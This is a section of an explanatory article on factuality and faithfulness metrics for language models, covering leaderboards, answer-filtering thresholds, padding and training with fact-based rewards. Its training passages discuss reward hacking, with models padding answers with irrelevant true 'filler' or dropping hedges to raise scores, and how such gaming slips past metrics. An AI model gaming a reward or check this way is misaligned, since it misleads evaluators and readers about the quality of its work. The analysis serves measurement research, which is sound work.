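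## How the scores are used to rank, monitor and train models

Developers use faithfulness and factuality scores to rank models, to monitor answers and block bad ones before anyone reads them, and to train new models. When the scores miss a nuanced error, the harm depends on the use. In a ranking, a model that drops hedges looks as faithful as one that keeps them. In monitoring, an unhedged claim reaches a reader, perhaps a patient with severe asthma who then takes a drug because of it. In training, the model gets no signal to avoid the error and may learn to make it more often.

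### Rankings with one verdict per text

Two prominent leaderboards for faithfulness to a source do not count facts. One is Google's FACTS Grounding, which fails a whole response for a single unsupported claim. Its second version, from December 2025, uses two models as judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A further check fails responses that are too vague to be useful. Without this check, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could pass by replying that the company "faced challenges".

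*The FACTS Leaderboard* reports how well the judges matched human labels on 320 responses. The published rates imply these counts:

| Judge | Unsupported responses caught, of 68 | Supported responses wrongly failed, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |

More than half of the responses that each judge failed were actually supported. Such mistakes also shrink the measured differences between models. GPT-5, as a judge, failed 46 of the 68 unsupported responses and 69 of the 252 supported ones, a gap of 40 percentage points between the two rates. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 32 points. If these rates were the same for every model tested, a true difference of 10 points between two models' rates of unsupported responses would appear as about 3.6 points in the average of the two judges.

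The published scores have margins of error of about 2 points, which account for the number of prompts but not for the judges' mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 74.2 per cent, while GPT-5 (69.6) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0) are too close to rank against each other. The judges' error rates may also differ between models, for example if one model's errors are mostly nuanced.

The other leaderboard comes from Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector called HHEM. Models summarize more than 7,700 private articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Vectara leaves out articles that a model declined to summarize, so it also publishes the share of articles each model summarized.

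When this version of the leaderboard opened, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10 per cent. These stronger models may have high rates because the prompt forbids any inference, and a model that reasons more may infer more. A single score per summary can't confirm this explanation, because it does not distinguish a sensible inference from an invented name.

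*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a second leaderboard that Vectara built because of limitations in existing detectors. The new leaderboard uses a language-model judge instead of HHEM.

### Rankings that count claims

OpenAI does count claims in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the tests it ran on a new model. A grading model with web access checks the claims, so these tests measure factuality. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card from 2025, gives three figures for each model:

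| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Responses with a major incorrect claim (%) | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

The last column shows whether a model lowered its error rate partly by writing less. GPT-5 main made fewer errors than GPT-4o, but also about one fewer correct claim per response. The choice of prompts also affects the error rate. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart from that card, GPT-5 thinking had an error rate of only 1.0 per cent on FActScore's biographies.

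Figures from different system cards don't seem comparable. AIgazine reports that in OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, 1.1 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 7.3 per cent of its responses had a major error. The rate for claims is a quarter of that in the first card, while the rate for responses is one and a half times as high. The same model is unlikely to have improved so much on one measure while getting worse on the other, so the test probably changed.

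Reports about the models of 2026 often give a hallucination rate without saying what it is a percentage of. According to The Next Web (2026), the rate fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, which could mean a share of claims or a share of answers. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8 per cent of claims were incorrect but 5.8 per cent of responses contained a major error, a sevenfold difference. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 per cent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. If this refers to the number of false claims and not their share, shorter answers could account for some of the drop.

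Tests that check claims against the web can also miss when a model misrepresents its source. If a model drops a source's "may" and the unhedged claim happens to be true, the grader will accept it.

*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two fact-based scores to rank research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Each agent writes articles on 100 subjects that each have a recent Wikipedia article rated as good by reviewers. Coverage, a form of recall, is the share of the Wikipedia article's facts that the agent's article also contains. Reference accuracy, a form of precision, is the share of the agent's statements that the cited web pages support.

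The agents rank differently on coverage and reference accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the best coverage, at 31 per cent, but its reference accuracy was 42 per cent. LangChain's open-source agent with GPT-5 had 21 per cent coverage and 68 per cent reference accuracy. Missing citations and paywalls also lower reference accuracy, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a supplementary measure.

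Agreement with a cited page is also of little use if the page is wrong. The LangChain agent running GPT-4.1 contradicted its own references in 3 per cent of its statements, but contradicted facts from Wikipedia in 25 per cent.

Neither count measures emphasis, so Wang and colleagues also have a language model compare each article with Wikipedia's on 39 writing criteria, including whether it gives each viewpoint due weight. On the neutrality criteria, the LangChain agent with GPT-5 won 54 per cent of the comparisons, while the system with the highest coverage won only 26 per cent. The language model's choices matched people's in 84 per cent of a sample of 390 writing decisions.

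Metrics that all count claims can still disagree about which model is best. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact to score human-written summaries and summaries from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All four metrics scored the human summaries above the models' summaries, but no model was the best of the five on every metric.

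These metrics checked claims against outside knowledge. When Liu and colleagues checked claims only against the source, the human summaries of scientific papers scored below the models' average. The instructions for these summaries invited writers to explain technical terms, and people did so with correct information from outside the papers more often than models did. Both results are valid, but only the check against the source measures faithfulness.

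### Setting a threshold for single answers

A company whose chatbot answers from retrieved documents can score each answer and withhold any that falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, it first needs people to label a sample of its own chatbot's answers. For each possible threshold, it can then count the unfaithful answers that would get through and the faithful ones that the system would withhold, and choose the threshold with the lowest cost:

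> cost = missed errors × cost of one miss + false alarms × cost of one false alarm

A default threshold such as HHEM's 0.5 may be far from the best choice for a particular use. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists results for answers written from retrieved documents. Vectara's detector raised no false alarms but caught only 27 per cent of the hallucinated answers. RT4CHART caught 72 per cent, and 84.5 per cent of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. For every 100 hallucinated answers, RT4CHART would therefore miss 45 fewer than Vectara's detector but raise about 13 false alarms. That makes RT4CHART the better choice unless a false alarm does more than about three times as much harm as a miss. In medicine, a miss will usually do far more harm than a false alarm.

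Metrics that report the share of claims that are supported, such as Ragas, create another difficulty. Suppose a system withholds answers that score below 0.8, and the answer is the earlier two-sentence asthma summary, which ends "It also helps in severe asthma." If the summary is split into three claims and a strict verifier accepts only two, it scores 2/3 and the system withholds it.

A fuller summary might add the number of participants, their mild asthma, the price rise and the clinics' decision. Six of its seven claims would then be supported, giving it a score of 0.86, so it would pass a threshold of 0.8 with the same dangerous sentence in it. That threshold allows two unsupported claims in a text with ten claims and four in a text with twenty. With a lenient verifier, both summaries would score 1 and pass any threshold.

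Averaging over many answers makes the error even harder to see. If ten out of 1,000 answers each contain one harmful false claim among seven, and all other claims are correct, the average score is 0.9986. The gap between GPT-5.2's two error rates may have a similar cause. If an answer makes seven claims, each with an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being wrong, about 5.5 per cent of such answers will contain at least one wrong claim.

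The system could instead withhold any answer that contains a rejected claim, but the more claims an answer makes, the more likely the verifier is to reject one by mistake. A reasonable compromise is to apply this rule only to claims that could do harm if wrong, such as claims about doses, who should take a drug and how certain its benefit is.

### Padding and length

Trivial facts, like sentences copied from the source, can raise factual precision. If 8 of a text's 10 facts are supported, adding ten trivial ones, such as "There was a trial" and "The trial had participants", raises precision from 0.80 to 0.90 without correcting either error.

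Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy called Core, which filters the extracted claims so that a metric counts only those that are informative and distinct from one another. "There was a trial" adds nothing to "The trial lasted eight weeks", so it would not count separately. If Core removed all ten trivial facts in the example, the score would return to 0.80.

Core can still let through padding that is new and informative but irrelevant to the question, so a metric may also need a test of relevance. Core doesn't help with a dropped hedge either, because "The drug helps in severe asthma" is both distinct and informative.

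Length affects precision even when nobody pads the text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write about 183 people and 140 other subjects at five lengths. As length increased from 100 to 500 words, precision fell from 94.5 to 90.5 per cent for the biographies and from 98.1 to 96.9 per cent for the other subjects.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations:

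- **Errors breed errors.** They altered a fact in the first sentence of each biography, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the text hardly changed (91.2 per cent, compared with 90.8 without the alteration).
- **Long texts are harder to continue accurately.** New passages were about equally precise however much text came before them.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it covered several.

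The evidence favours the third explanation, which also fits the drop in precision from 97 per cent in first sentences to 92 per cent in second sentences. But GPT-4o wrote these texts from memory, and a model given a source may not run out of reliable facts in the same way.

### Training on a fact-based score

A developer can also use a metric as a reward to make a model more likely to produce high-scoring texts. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five such methods and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They then trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with each method and scored the results with VeriScore. The table shows the results for 490 biographies. In the last column, a supported claim earns credit only if it is relevant to the prompt.

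| Training method | Claims per biography | Precision (%) | Precision with relevance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

FAITH has the highest precision because it trained the model to answer in a few words, which leaves its biographies with almost no information. Its reward suits short questions with one correct answer. The only other significant gain was FactGRPO's small rise in F1@20 with relevance, from 0.325 to 0.342.

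These results are weak evidence against the methods at full scale. Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, adjusted a small set of added weights and used less training than the original papers. But the analysis of the rewards doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. If S is the number of supported claims and T the total, FactGRPO's reward is:

> reward = S ÷ (1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × relevance grade

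The weights a and b control how much detail and relevance count. In the padding example, the first term rises from 8/11, or 0.73, to 18/21, or 0.86. The released version sets a to zero, but the first term is still higher for longer texts of equal precision: 16 supported claims out of 20 give 0.76, while 8 out of 10 give 0.73. The relevance grade has too little influence to offset this.

Amatya and colleagues call true but irrelevant claims "filler" and found them in 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies. They describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The reward does rise with the amount of filler, but the experiment does not show that training made filler more common. The 36 per cent figure is at the low end of the range for the methods that answered at length, and FactGRPO produced fewer claims than the untrained model.

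Training on a reward can also push a model to drop hedges. Suppose the extractor skips hypothetical statements, as VeriScore's does, and the verifier is lenient. If a summary contains two correct claims about the asthma trial and the hedged statement "may also help in severe asthma", the extractor would return only the two claims, and the first term of the reward would be 2/3. Without "may", the hedged statement would become a third claim, the verifier would accept it, and the term would rise to 3/4.

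#### How far the measurement moves the result

Choices in the scoring changed the results more than any of the five methods did. In separate checks, Amatya and colleagues found that:

- VeriScore extracted the same list of claims in two runs for fewer than half of the responses.
- On a second set of prompts, FAITH's precision was 10 per cent if responses without claims scored zero, and 78 per cent if the average left them out.
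- A different target number of claims, K, could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses.
- Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that answered at length, and changed their order.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84 per cent, though they agreed with each other on only 78 per cent. Among the claims they agreed on, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of those it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. Its precision scores are therefore probably too low, and a model trained on them would often lose reward for true claims. The relevance filter was also right more often about the claims it kept (99 per cent) than about those it removed (55 per cent), so the last column of the table probably overstates the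 amount of filler.

#### Learning from two imperfect metrics

One response to unreliable metrics is to train only on cases where several agree. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had each model write two similar summaries of the same text. They used two metrics to pick the more faithful summary, SBERTScore, which compares sentence embeddings, and SummaC, which measures entailment. Neither metric counts facts. They dropped the pairs on which the metrics disagreed and trained the model on the rest to favour the preferred summaries.

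This filter should improve accuracy if the metrics' mistakes are independent. If each metric ranks 80 per cent of the pairs correctly, both are right on 64 per cent and both are wrong on 4 per cent. They therefore agree on 68 per cent of the pairs and are right on 94 per cent of those (0.64/0.68). In the experiment, the metrics agreed on 63 to 73 per cent of the pairs. But shared mistakes also produce agreement. If neither metric detects a missing "may", both could score the unhedged summary higher for some irrelevant reason, and the filter would keep the pair.

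On BBC articles, training raised the AlignScore of BART, a small model from 2019, from 61.9 to 86.6. LLaMA 3.2 gained less, from 86.1 to 88.7. The filter didn't always help, since BART and GPT-J did slightly better on Reddit posts when Ye and colleagues combined the two metrics without it.

AlignScore is also an automatic metric, and Ramprasad and Wallace found that harmless edits change both its scores and SummaC's. Some of the improvement could therefore come from features that affect both metrics but that people would ignore. When ChatGPT classified the errors by type, wrong nouns, predicates and quantities had mostly become less common, but there was no separate type for errors of order, certainty or omission.

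The trained models also left out more detail. In seven of eight comparisons of overall quality, ChatGPT preferred the models' summaries from before this training, often because they were more detailed. A model can safely avoid contradicting the source by leaving out a detail, but leaving out a qualifier such as "mild" or "which they did not test" creates a nuanced error.

### What to report with a score

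Anyone who publishes a fact-based score should give readers enough information to interpret it:

- **The fact unit:** whether the metric counts names, triples, atomic facts or longer claims, and which model extracts them.
- **The verifier:** the model, its prompt, and whether it must reject a claim that is more certain or broader than the evidence.
- **The source:** the document supplied to the model, Wikipedia or web search results, and what happens to claims on which the source is silent.
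- **Agreement with people by type of error:** how many wrong names, dropped hedges and reversed events the metric catches, and how often it flags faithful texts.

Amatya and colleagues also recommend publishing the number of claims and the share of prompts a model declines, which would expose padding and one-word answers.

A report for an imaginary summarizer might read:

> Factual precision is 0.90, because 1,800 of the 2,000 atomic facts in 200 summaries were supported when checked against the full article. In a separate test on 300 labelled summaries, the metric flagged 45 of the 50 with wrong names or numbers, 12 of the 40 with dropped hedges or widened scope, none of the 10 with reversed events, and 15 of the 200 faithful summaries.

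Based on these figures, a hospital could rely on the score to find wrong names and numbers, but would still need someone to check the certainty of each claim and the order of events.
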